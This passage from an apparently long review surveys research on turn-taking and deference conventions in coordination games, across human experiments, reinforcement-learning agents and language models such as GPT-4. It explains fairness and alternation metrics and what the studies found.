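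Hawkins and Goldstone measured how long these disputes lasted in each round. At high stakes, players held out longer at first, but after roughly the first fifth of the game their disputes became shorter than those at low stakes. The researchers' explanation is that fighting over the better target every round was unpleasant enough at high stakes to push pairs towards a lasting rule, while pairs at low stakes could keep sorting it out as they went along.

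The low-stakes pairs who could see each other were as efficient and equal as the high-stakes pairs, but their behavior was much less settled into a pattern. Visible movement can help people form a convention, but it can also let them coordinate without one.

Moeller and colleagues also studied how players on the see-through touchscreen use what they see. Ten of the 19 human pairs took turns, either every round or in longer blocks. Five settled on one player's favourite, which amounts to deference, and four failed to coordinate. The people who took turns were as likely to start a switch away from their own favourite as towards it. When questioned afterwards, 14 of the 20 players in the turn-taking pairs understood the payoffs, compared with one of the other 18. The others may have failed to take turns because they didn't understand the game, or they may have understood less because a pair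 stuck on one option has less chance to learn what the alternatives pay.

None of the nine pairs of macaque monkeys took turns without special training. Five pairs settled on one animal's preferred colour. The other four always chose the same side of the screen, and because the colours changed sides at random, each animal got its favourite about half the time, as it would with a public coin toss. After practising with a human partner, two of the monkeys learned to switch between their favourites by racing. Whichever moved first got its preferred colour, and the slower one followed. The humans' turn-taking seems to have involved some giving way.

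### Whether an earlier settlement carries over

Romero and Zhang ran the most direct test of precedent. Each of 144 students played five long games, each with a new partner. Whoever yielded got nothing, and both lost a point if they failed to coordinate. One player's favourite outcome always paid that player 10, while the other's paid 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, depending on the game. Half the students played the games in rising order of that payoff and half in reverse, so both groups played the game with payoffs of 30 and 10 third, one after games with more equal payoffs and the other after games with less equal ones.

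Before that game, half the participants had started with equal stakes, where alternation gives both players equal turns and equal earnings. The other half had started with stakes of 50 for one player and 10 for the other, where alternation leaves one with five times as much as the other.

| In the game with stakes of 30 and 10 | Took equal turns | Equalised earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes had started equal | 33% | 14% |
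| Stakes had started very unequal | 19% | 25% |

These differences are in the direction Romero and Zhang expected, but they are only suggestive because there were just 12 independent groups of students on each side. When the researchers pooled all the games with unequal stakes, the odds of equalising earnings rather than turns were about 4.5 times higher for students who had started with very unequal stakes.

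Individual histories had a larger effect. If both players had equalised earnings with earlier partners, they were 86 percentage points more likely to equalise them with each other than a pair with no such experience. If only one had, the increase was 19 points. For equal turns, the corresponding increases were 48 and 15 points.

The players who kept equalising earnings seem to have carried over the principle and worked out a new schedule from it, which goes further than repeating a precedent. At stakes of 50 and 10, the player with the smaller prize needs five turns for every one the other gets. At 40 and 10 the ratio is four to one, so repeating the previous game's sequence would no longer have equalised earnings.

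Some of the effect may come from the kind of people who manage to equalise earnings. Romero and Zhang argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because turn-taking became more common from game to game among the students who started with very unequal stakes. But those students' stakes were also becoming more equal, which could have made coordination easier. The comparison between the two orders is better evidence on this point, because the experimenters decided who got which order.

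In the unequal games, the convention that earned the highest total differed from the one that split earnings equally. Only 5% of pairs maximised the total by always giving the player with the larger prize their favourite outcome. Another 5% always gave the other player theirs, which earns the least of any arrangement that avoids failures. More pairs took equal turns (23%) or equalised earnings (18%), and the rest never settled on a convention.

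In one game with stakes of 20 and 10, a player kept offering to alternate while the partner held out for equal earnings. They averaged 4.5 points each, and both would have earned more under either proposal. Romero and Zhang found that players' preferences in such disputes tended to be self-serving, with those who had the larger prize favouring equal turns and those who had the smaller one favouring equal earnings.

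Cason and colleagues found that people also pass turn-taking on to new partners. Each student played the fishermen's game with seven partners in succession. In the mild version, pairs took turns in 20% of games when neither player had successfully taken turns before, in 28% when one had, and in all 48 games when both had. In the sharp version, the figures were 7%, 24% and 100%. People who readily take turns will gain experience of it sooner, so the 100% figures partly reflect who was in those pairs.

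Some experienced players still taught their partners to take turns. When one partner was experienced and the pair went on to take turns, the experienced one usually started it, in 29 of 42 cases. The typical teacher yielded in the first round, and the partner understood and yielded in the second. One student alternated for 11 rounds while the partner insisted every time, and the partner began to yield only after the student gave up. Pairs that had started taking turns stopped in only 9 of 664 games.

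A newer experiment separates knowing how to form a convention from knowing which one to use. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) showed pairs of people two coloured squares at a time and rewarded them for picking the same colour. Neither player had any reason to favour a colour, so there was no conflict of preference. Some pairs coordinated by building up a shared ranking of all seven colours. When 21 people from these pairs came back to play with newcomers, the new pairs formed a ranking faster, but not the one the experienced player had used before.

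### Using these results as a benchmark

Human rates of turn-taking vary too much to provide a single benchmark for AI agents. In Brocas and Carrillo's study, the teachers' rate rose from 25% to 67% after one game's practice, and in the fishermen's game a change in the payoffs halved the rate. A fair comparison would have to match the payoffs, the number of rounds and the amount of practice, and use the same definition of turn-taking. Moeller and colleagues include turns taken in long blocks, while Cason and colleagues require strict alternation.

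A ten-round game would be long enough to catch many of the pairs who would take turns, since those who did so in the fishermen's game needed a median of three rounds to start. It would miss the slower negotiations that Romero and Zhang saw, in which one pair needed more than 60 rounds to agree.

Most of the players were students with only a few cents at stake in each round, and they had the same partner throughout each game. Brocas and Carrillo cite earlier work in which people behaved very differently when their partner kept changing. Hawkins and Goldstone note that turn-taking may break down when partners change, because a player has to know what happened in the previous round to know whose turn it is.

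We also learn little from these experiments about deference by rank or group. Most of the players were anonymous, and the experimenters assigned any difference between them at random. Players who knew that one of them was older, was more senior or had arrived first might have settled the same games more quickly by deferring to that person than by taking turns.

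## Simulations with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. Simulated agents start with no idea of fairness, seniority or turns, so researchers can watch whether a convention appears and trace its origin. Most of the experiments below predate 2025 and used small agents that are primitive by today's standards. The newest, from 2026, use a simple learner because its workings are easy to inspect.

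### How two learners adapt to each other

A common method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an entry for every move in every situation it can recognise. Each entry estimates how much reward will follow, now and later, if the agent makes that move. After each move, the agent corrects the entry:

new estimate = old estimate + μ × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

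The learning rate μ sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose one of the exes currently rates the better coffee shop at 1, goes there alone and earns 3 points. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0, the estimate rises to 1 + 0.3 × (3 − 1), or 1.6. A clash, which earns 0 points, would have lowered it to 0.7. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random, less often as training goes on.

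In independent Q-learning, each agent has its own table of value estimates and treats the other agent as part of its environment. Each agent keeps changing its behaviour in response to the other, so its estimates are based on how the other used to behave.

Early luck can turn into dominance. If A happens to visit the better shop a few times while B is at the worse one, both earn something, so each raises its estimate of the shop it chose and goes back there. When B tries the better shop, it meets A there and earns nothing, which reinforces B's preference for the worse shop. B would earn more if they alternated, but it can't start alternating unless A does too.

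To take turns, the agents also need tables that account for the previous round. After a round in which they chose different shops, they settle into dominance if both learn to repeat their moves and into rotation if both learn to switch. They can also get stuck in clashes. If both rate the better shop highest, both choose it, lower their estimates of it, and may then move to the worse shop together. Exploration can break the deadlock if at least one agent is still exploring.

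### Learning to share the better coffee shop

In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019) simulated the two versions of the Battle of the Exes that Hawkins and Goldstone had given to people. Agents committed to a target before moving in the first version and could change direction on the way in the second. In the first, each agent received only the result of the last round, which was the high reward, the low reward or a clash. In the second, it also received both agents' positions.

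When the agents had to commit, they could always learn to take turns, but only with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 rounds. The researchers, who described these results as still in progress, put the number of rounds humans need at around 25.

In the moving version, the agents learned to put off the decision by endlessly switching direction, so the researchers had to cap the length of a round. Turn-taking disappeared with a discount factor of 0.99, although seeing each other move had helped people.

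Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then changed how the agents valued their rewards. Each agent subtracted from its reward α times the amount it had fallen behind the other over the last two rounds, and β times the amount it had got ahead. The researchers call the case where α is larger than β loss aversion, though it is a dislike of falling behind.

Suppose the rewards are 3 and 2, with α at 0.5 and β at 0. An agent that always gets the low reward falls 2 points behind over two rounds, so it values each 2-point reward at only 1. Agents that alternate are level over any two rounds, and each still averages 2.5. The advantage of alternating over being dominated therefore grows from 0.5 to 1.5 points a round.

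With α at 0.5, fairness between the agents approached 1 within 10,000 rounds in both versions. This is weaker evidence of turn-taking than it looks, because the researchers used Hawkins and Goldstone's equality measure, which ignores the order of wins. Agents that took turns winning in long blocks would score 1, just as agents that alternated every round would. A pair in which neither agent ever got the high reward would also score 1, because the researchers assigned that value to such cases, and they report that some pairs may clash forever. They also built part of the fairness into the rewards, so the agents did not learn it unaided.

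### The Honey-Jar Game

Taking turns gets harder when more than two agents want the same thing. *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents* (Papadopoulos, 2020) extended the Battle of the Exes to larger groups, and Papadopoulos and colleagues now call the extended version the Honey-Jar Game.

In their story, a group of bear cubs share one jar of honey. Each cub starts two steps away. In every round, each cub either takes a step or stays put, and all of them can see where the others are. The episode ends as soon as at least one cub reaches the jar, or after 100 rounds if none does. With *n* cubs, the rewards are:

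| Who reaches the jar | Reward for each cub that reaches it |
|---|---|
| One cub alone | 100 |
| Several at once, but not all | 100/*n* |
| All at once | 0 |

A cub that doesn't reach the jar gets nothing. In a harsher variant, cubs that tie get 100/*n*² each.

The rewards tempt cubs to go out of turn. Suppose two of the three cubs are one step from the jar, the third is further back, and it is the first cub's turn. The second cub gets 33 points if it also steps forward and nothing if it waits, like the fisherman sent to a very bad spot, who does better that day by joining the other at the good one. But in a steady rotation each cub gets 100 points every third episode, so a patient cub should not want to break the rotation for an extra 33.

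Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 independent Q-learners. Pairs trained for 1,000 episodes and groups of ten for 385,281. The discount factor was 0.999, which was meant to give later rewards a lot of weight. Some agents saw only the cubs' positions, while others also remembered which cub, if any, had won alone in the previous episode.

That memory is enough for a fixed rotation, in which B goes after A, C goes after B, and so on. Only the agents with memory seem able to represent a rotation, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that both kinds could. An agent that sees only positions begins every episode in the same situation, so once its table has stopped changing and it no longer explores, it will do the same thing every time. The agents with memory are therefore the better test.

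### How to score a rotation

The usual fairness measures divide a minimum by a maximum. Reward fairness, for example, divides the lowest total payoff in the group by the highest. With more than two agents, the payoffs in between don't affect the score. Papadopoulos and colleagues also leave out agents that earned nothing, because a single one would reduce the score to zero however evenly the rest shared. So if A and B take turns and C never gets any honey, reward fairness is a perfect 1.

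Their alternative is a set of alternation measures, first published in a short conference paper, *Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents' Turn-Taking* (Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla, 2021). Each measure scores every window of *n* consecutive episodes and averages the scores. The three main ones are complete alternation (CALT), exclusive alternation (EALT) and absolute alternation (AALT). An arrival means one agent reaching the jar in one episode, so a tie between two agents counts as two arrivals.

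| Measure | Score for one window of *n* episodes |
|---|---|
| CALT | (agents that arrive at least once ÷ all arrivals)² × (agents that stay back, averaged over the episodes ÷ (*n* − 1)) |
| EALT | (episodes with a sole winner ÷ *n*) × (agents that arrive at least once ÷ *n*) |
| AALT | agents with exactly one sole win ÷ all arrivals |

All three equal 1 under perfect alternation. Papadopoulos and colleagues treat CALT as the main measure because it penalises both ties and repeat winners.

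Consider three agents and six episodes with the winners A, B, C, {A and B}, C, A, where the braces mark a tie. There are four windows of three episodes:

| Window | CALT | EALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, {A and B} | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| C, {A and B}, C | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0 |
| {A and B}, C, A | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the window B, C, {A and B}, all three agents arrive at least once and there are four arrivals, so the first factor of CALT is (3/4)², or 0.56. Two agents stay back in each of the first two episodes and one in the third, for an average of 5/3. Dividing this by 2 gives the second factor, 5/6, so CALT is 0.56 × 5/6, or 0.47. Two of the three episodes have a sole winner and all three agents arrive, so EALT is 2/3 × 1, or 0.67. B and C each have exactly one sole win, so AALT is 2 divided by 4 arrivals, or 0.5. In the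 window C, {A and B}, C, AALT is zero because C wins alone twice and nobody wins alone exactly once.

Reward fairness for the six episodes is 0.57, since B earns 133 points and A earns 233. If the same results came in the order A, A, C, C, B, {A and B}, reward fairness would still be 0.57. But CALT would fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and AALT from 0.50 to 0.38, because both measures are lower when an agent's wins are bunched together.

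### Worse than chance

A score of 0.5 on one of these measures could be good or bad, depending on what agents would get by chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore compare the learners with random agents, which move or stay with equal probability in every round. Two random agents reach the jar together in 18.5% of episodes, and one of them wins alone in the rest. The pair captures 82% of the available reward. Neither agent has an advantage, so their wins even out and they score 0.97 on fairness.

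Larger random groups collide more often. With ten agents, only 19% of episodes have a sole winner. The researchers calculated the expected CALT scores from probability theory, and simulations of 10,000 episodes matched them closely.

The learners did worse than this. A follow-up from May 2026 by Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives scores for both kinds of agent. These are the results when agents that tie get 100/*n* each:

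| Agents | CALT, random | CALT, no memory | CALT, memory | EALT, random | EALT, no memory | EALT, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.315 | 0.322 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.513 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.410 | 0.087 | 0.099 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.251 | 0.029 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 0.166 |

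Agents with memory scored 34% to 74% below the random baseline on CALT, with the smallest gap in pairs and the largest in groups of five. Yet reward fairness was often above 0.9. Groups of five, for example, scored 0.96 on reward fairness and 0.06 on CALT. Groups of ten scored about the same on CALT as a group would if 2.2 of its agents rotated perfectly and the others never reached the jar.

The follow-up reports a CALT shortfall of only 7% to 35% because it divides the gap below chance by the distance between chance and perfect alternation, instead of by the chance score. For example, three agents with memory score 0.142 against a chance score of 0.359, which is a shortfall of 60% when divided by the chance score and 34% by the follow-up's method.

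In the middle-sized groups, the low scores look more like a result of crowding than of the concentrated access to which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute them. If one agent won alone every time, EALT would be 1/*n*, or 0.33 with three agents and 0.2 with five. The learners scored lower than this, so many episodes must have had no sole winner. Agents that keep arriving together and splitting a small reward would produce both the low alternation scores and the nearly equal earnings. In pairs, by contrast, one agent came to monopolise the jar, and the ordinary fairness measures detected this.

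The learners' alternation scores rose early in training, while they were still exploring a lot, and then fell below the baseline as exploration declined. The researchers think a simple learner has difficulty connecting letting another agent win now with winning several episodes later. All the agents also reduced their exploration on the same schedule, which may have locked them into a bad pattern together.

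The researchers tested a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, to check whether the table was the problem. In groups of three, the networks scored 0.126 on CALT, compared with 0.134 for the tables and 0.359 for chance. But these agents had no memory of the last winner, so once trained they could not tell whose turn it was. The table was therefore probably not the problem, but the test provides little evidence about deep learners that have memory.

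Papadopoulos and colleagues tested one exploration schedule and one set of learning parameters in one family of games, and they describe the outcome only as a documented failure case. It is not yet known whether better learning methods would beat the random baseline. The argument for having a baseline holds either way, because random agents can score 0.97 on fairness.

### Faster measures for larger groups

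Alternation measures take a long time to compute for large groups because every window contains as many episodes as there are agents. The May 2026 follow-up introduces a faster family of measures called Rotational Periodicity, which needs only one pass through the results.

Each agent receives two scores. The rhythm score compares the agent's average wait between sole wins with the ideal wait of *n* − 1 episodes, dividing the smaller number by the larger. The frequency score compares the agent's number of sole wins with an equal share. The overall score averages the two for each agent, then averages the results across agents.

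For example, the sequences ABABABAB and ABBAABBA give each agent four wins, so both score 1 on frequency. The second sequence bunches the wins, so it scores only 0.78 on rhythm and 0.89 overall. Its CALT score is lower still, at 0.68.

With two agents, the new measure was six times faster to compute than a typical alternation measure, and with ten it was 20 times faster, taking 0.7 seconds instead of 13. On artificial sequences with 2,000 agents it was about 1,200 times faster. The two measures ranked the results in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 across 30 sets of results from learners and random agents.

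That agreement may partly reflect how these agents failed. Many stopped winning alone, which lowers both the rhythm and the frequency of solo wins. Agents that win equally often but at irregular intervals would be a harder test of whether the measure that takes less computation can replace those that take more.

### Learned pecking orders

Agents that cannot rotate may still learn to defer. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put six agents at a time into a game they call Chicken Coop. In each episode, the game pairs the agents at random, and each pair plays one round of Chicken, a close relative of Hawk–Dove:

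| | Opponent: dove | Opponent: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Agent: hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Each agent had its own neural network and trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents saw only which opponent they were facing and had no record of earlier rounds. They therefore could not take turns within a pair, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would have preferred to.

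Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate groups of agents. Each group settled into a dominance hierarchy, in which one member of every pair regularly played hawk and the other dove. The groups formed 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times. Since the agents started out alike, their ranks seem to have come from chance events early in training.

Almost all of the 248 hierarchies were linear, with one agent above all the others, a second above all but the first, and so on down. Only 17 contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If a coin toss had decided each pair separately, only about 2% of hierarchies would have been linear. Perhaps an agent that learns to press one opponent becomes bolder with the others, as happens in some animals.

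The top agent always plays hawk against a dove and averages 5 points a round. The others average 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2, in rank order. If the agents couldn't recognise one another and all randomised at equilibrium, each would play hawk 5/13 of the time and average about −0.8 points a round. The hierarchy therefore leaves the top five agents better off and the bottom one worse off.

The researchers tested the role of recognition by sometimes replacing the opponent's identity with a random label. The more often they did so, the weaker the dominance relationships became.

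The hierarchies could also outlast the agents that formed them. Rachum and colleagues moved some trained agents into groups of untrained ones. With just two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers typically reproduced 80% of the original relationships among themselves, compared with 50% expected by chance. A newcomer that played hawk against an experienced superior usually lost 10 points, so it had an incentive to defer. The experienced agents recognised opponents only by number, so each newcomer in effect inherited the rank of the agent that previously had its number, and the group followed a precedent set by agents that were no longer there.

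### Going along with the largest group

Deference can also form between groups that want different things. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) had 24 agents roam a field of berries in five colours. An agent earned 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Agents could replant unripe berries in any colour, and berries ripened faster when more of the field was the same colour. All the agents would gain from a single-colour field, but they preferred different colours.

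The agents were "model-free", meaning they learned from past rewards without planning ahead or reasoning about what others expected. In one long simulation, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups with other favourites. Each group began by planting its own colour. The blue group later switched to planting red, followed by the yellow group, and the field gradually turned redder. Both groups gained from the faster growth, though each red berry was worth half as much to them as to the red group.

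With four groups of equal size, no colour took over. The agents kept replanting one another's berries and earned much less. They also made more use of a beam that temporarily removed other agents from the game.

An existing arrangement could persist even when no agent preferred it. If the field started entirely yellow, the agents left it that way, even in a test where all of them preferred red. Replanting takes time away from eating, and a few red berries in a yellow field ripen slowly, so no agent gains much by starting the change alone.

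Free-riding was also an obstacle. When all the agents liked the same colour but the field started out mixed, they stopped replanting once about 58% of the berries were that colour. Beyond that point, each did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. Players in the Battle of the Sexes only have to agree on a convention, whereas these agents also had to replant berries to establish one.

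### Agents that talk over each other

Agents can fail to take turns even when they have the same goal. *Neural Agents Struggle to Take Turns in Bidirectional Emergent Communication* (Taillandier, Hupkes and colleagues, 2023) describes a cooperative task in which neural-network agents had to exchange information over a shared channel. Talking at the same time made it harder to communicate.

In simulations by Taillandier and colleagues, the agents did not consistently learn to take turns speaking, although those that did performed better. Forcing agents to take turns could also help them learn the task more quickly. Neither agent could gain anything by keeping the channel to itself, so the agents failed because they had trouble finding the convention, not because their interests conflicted.

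### Agents that anticipate learning

Ordinary reinforcement learners adjust to what other agents do without considering how their own actions will change what the others learn. Opponent-shaping algorithms, such as LOLA and M-FOS, account for this. Rachum and colleagues suggest that an opponent-shaping agent might train others to place it high in the hierarchy, but they did not test this.

The same ability could also work against dominance. An agent that always gets the worse coffee shop could keep going to the better one, despite repeated clashes, until the other agent began to alternate. A simple Q-learner gives up after a few clashes because its estimate of that move's value falls. An agent that expected its partner to change might hold out longer, but if both agents reasoned this way, they could spend a long time clashing.

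## Language models in repeated games without messages

Unlike the agents in the last section, which changed with experience, a language model usually keeps the same parameters throughout a repeated game. In each round it reads a prompt containing the rules and the history so far, so it can learn about its partner only from that history. But it starts with some relevant knowledge, because its training text almost certainly includes discussions of the Battle of the Sexes and of taking turns as a way to solve it.

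Results from these games are hard to interpret. A model that fails to take turns may have missed the pattern in its partner's moves, or seen it and still chosen badly. If the model does take turns, it may have reached an arrangement with its partner or just remembered the textbook answer.

### GPT-4 and a partner that alternates

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. All date from 2023 or earlier and are now several generations old. The researchers called the two options J and F and told the models there would be ten rounds. Each model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not reason in writing before it chose.

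One partner was a short program that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner in only five and earned 50 points. Matching the partner in every round would have earned it 85.

Insisting for a while can be sensible because a partner might give in, but in this game GPT-4 could gain overall only if the partner gave in after the first clash. Each time GPT-4 insisted on the partner's turn, it lost 7 points. If the partner had then given in for good, GPT-4 would have gained 3 points on each of the partner's remaining turns, and the partner had only five turns in the whole game. GPT-4 was still insisting in round 10, when it could no longer gain anything by doing so.

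Some people were just as stubborn in the fishermen's game, but they had more reason to be, because insisting earned a higher payoff than yielding even on the partner's turn.

Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt explained GPT-4's failure to alternate. They shuffled the order of the options, replaced J and F with other letters, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. GPT-4 coordinated half the time in every combination. It also failed to alternate when the prompt described a cooking competition or a joint project. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it switched to choosing that option every round.

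However, GPT-4 could predict the pattern. When the researchers asked it what its partner would do next, it was right from round 5 onwards. When they showed it the same kind of game between two other players, it was right from round 3, which is about as early as possible because it takes two rounds to see a single switch.

GPT-4 could recognise the alternation by the middle of the game at the latest, but it failed to make good use of that ability. It may not have formed a prediction when it only had to choose a move. The researchers asked for predictions separately, and a model that has to answer with one letter can't write down what it expects and then work out the best reply.

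### Predicting before choosing

Akata and colleagues then combined the two steps in predict-then-act prompting, which they call social chain-of-thought. The model first predicts its partner's move, then uses that prediction to choose its own. Prompted this way, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5 and coordinated with the alternating program in 80% of rounds. These figures are consistent with a game in which GPT-4 failed to coordinate in rounds 2 and 4 but coordinated in every other round, which would have earned it 71 points.

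That result comes from games in which GPT-4 was the first player. The full set of pairings is less flattering:

| GPT-4's partner | GPT-4 first, choosing directly | GPT-4 first, predicting | GPT-4 second, choosing directly | GPT-4 second, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that alternates | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Program that always insists | 60% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of rounds in which the two players coordinated. As the second player, GPT-4 did worse with the alternating program when it made a prediction before choosing than when it chose directly. When it chose directly, it gave in to an insistent program for six rounds as the first player but never as the second. The two players' incentives are symmetric, so a player reasoning from the payoffs alone would have no reason to treat the two positions so differently.

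These figures shouldn't carry much weight individually, because each seems to describe a single game of ten rounds. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, and the researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time.

When two copies of GPT-4 chose directly, they coordinated in 60% of rounds, apparently always on the second player's favourite, which would give the first player 42 points and the second 60. When both predicted the other's move before choosing, they coordinated in every round, always on the first player's favourite, and scored 100 and 70. Predicting eliminated the failures to coordinate, but the resulting convention was permanent deference, which scores zero on Hawkins and Goldstone's measure of equality.

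Both copies may have expected the first player's favourite because it was also the option that came first in the example prompts. Whatever the reason, a player that always makes the best reply to its prediction cannot start a rotation. Suppose each copy expects the other to repeat its last move. Once they have coordinated, the best reply is to repeat as well, so their first success becomes a precedent. The pattern changes only if one of them makes a move that looks like a mistake. The human teachers in the fishermen's game did something like this when they yielded first.

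Predicting also leaves a player open to a stubborn partner. When a copy that predicted first met one that chose directly, the predicting copy did nearly all the yielding, whichever seat it had:

| Who predicts | Rounds coordinated | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 42 | 60 |
| First player only | 90% | 63 | 90 |
| Second player only | 100% | 100 | 70 |
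| Both | 100% | 100 | 70 |

The points follow from the coordination rates and from how often the first player chose its favourite. If the partner chooses directly, a player earns more by predicting: 63 points instead of 42 in the first seat, and 70 instead of 60 in the second. But the partner gains even more, 30 points in one case and 58 in the other. If an owner paid to improve an agent in this way, most of the benefit would go to the partner.

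### Playing against people

Akata and colleagues also tested the technique on 195 people recruited online. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers told participants that their opponent might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4, which either chose its move directly or predicted the participant's move first.

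In the Battle of the Sexes, people earned more against the version that predicted first, and matched its choices more often. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was 81 for people's scores and 13 for how often the players matched. Both count as strong evidence of a difference. Predicting first made no detectable difference to people's scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People were more likely to think that the predicting version was human.

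The improvement does not establish that people and GPT-4 took turns, because a match counts the same whichever player's favourite is chosen. GPT-4 could also have matched people more often, and raised their scores, by giving in more readily. The games between copies of GPT-4 make that a serious possibility.

### What broader surveys of models can tell us

Several later studies reused the same game with newer models. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Native speakers corrected the translated prompts. Pairs of agents played ten rounds with payoffs of 10 and 7, and in only some games did they know the number of rounds in advance.

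Buscemi and colleagues found that outcomes in their games depended on the model, the language and the personality in the prompt. The effect of language is the most interesting, because translating the rules leaves the payoffs unchanged. If a pair of agents plays differently in Arabic and in French, something other than the payoffs explains the difference, such as a habit or an association with the wording.

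Assigning personalities makes the experiment a weaker test of conventions that arise without instructions. The prompt made each agent either "cooperative" or "selfish" without telling it which the other was. In the Battle of the Sexes, it isn't obvious what a cooperative agent should do. If cooperative agents take the word to mean yielding, two of them will go to each other's favourite event and miss each other, just as two selfish agents will if both insist on their own. Many student pairs in Brocas and Carrillo's experiment began by both yielding in this way.

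*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger survey, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their coordination rates all fell between 0.62 and 0.85, and Affonso concludes that models have converged on how they coordinate.

For conflicts of preference, that range means much less than it seems to. The rate is the share of rounds in which the players made matching choices, and it covers six games:

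| Game | What the players want | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, two versions | To match, but on different options | Both gain, one more than the other |
| Stag hunt, two versions | To match, and both prefer the same option | Both gain, though perhaps less than they could |
| Focal point | To match on any option | Both gain |
| Matching pennies | One wants to match, the other wants to differ | One wins and the other loses |

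Only the two versions of the Battle of the Sexes contain a conflict of preference. In a stag hunt, both players earn most by hunting the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. In matching pennies, two skilled players would match half the time, so a higher rate of matching isn't better.

If the six games count equally and a model matches in half the rounds of matching pennies, a pooled rate of 0.62 could mean that it matched in anywhere from 11% to 100% of Battle of the Sexes rounds. The share would be 11% if the model matched in every round of the stag hunts and the focal-point game, and higher if it did worse in those games. For a pooled rate of 0.85, the range is 80% to 100%. Affonso does not report a separate result for the Battle of the Sexes, but has published the round-by-round data needed to calculate one.

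Even a separate rate would not distinguish turn-taking from deference, since perfect versions of both would score 1. Affonso's other measure for these games, how often a model chose its favourite option, would help, because it should be near one half under turn-taking and near 0 or 1 under deference.

The nine most capable models never played another language model, only fixed programs, with one trial for each combination. In the Battle of the Sexes, the three programs written for such games always chose the first option, always chose the second, or alternated. Across those three, a model that always chose its favourite option would match half the time, as would one that tossed a coin. These trials can show whether a model follows another player's pattern, but not whether two models would form a convention together.

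### Yielding too readily

Affonso's results for Chicken, which the study classes as a game about risk, are more relevant to conflicts of preference. In this game, which Rachum and colleagues used to study pecking orders, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight (hawk) or swerve (dove). Affonso's index of risk-taking, based on how often a model went straight, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models.

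Under either turn-taking or deference, exactly one driver goes straight in each round. If two of these models kept to such low rates when they met, both would swerve in at least 82% of rounds. They would rarely crash, but they would not have settled who gives way. Whether this lowers their scores depends on the payoffs, since two players who both take the cautious option may do about as well as players who take turns, as in Snowdrift.

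This is almost the reverse of GPT-4's stubbornness in the Battle of the Sexes. Affonso suggests that training penalises extreme outputs, which could make models avoid risky-looking moves in any game. Such a model would work well with a partner willing to take the lead, but poorly with another model equally reluctant to lead. It would also always lose out to an agent that went straight every time.

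The models in the survey differed most in games of cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These differences matter for rotations like the fishermen's, which last only if each player expects the other to respond to a broken turn and believes future turns are worth waiting for.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after a partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after a partner had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84% and 0.3%. Threats from either model would be credible, but one accidental defection might end a rotation between two such players. Models also differed in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro went from 54% cooperation in round 9 to none in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. In a ten-round version of the fishermen's game, a player like Gemini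 3 Pro would probably refuse the last bad turn, a temptation that does not arise in the Battle of the Sexes.

These dispositions can also change when an owner upgrades an agent. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. An upgraded agent might therefore stop taking turns with another agent, even though their history still shows whose turn it is.

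### Choosing a convention from a list

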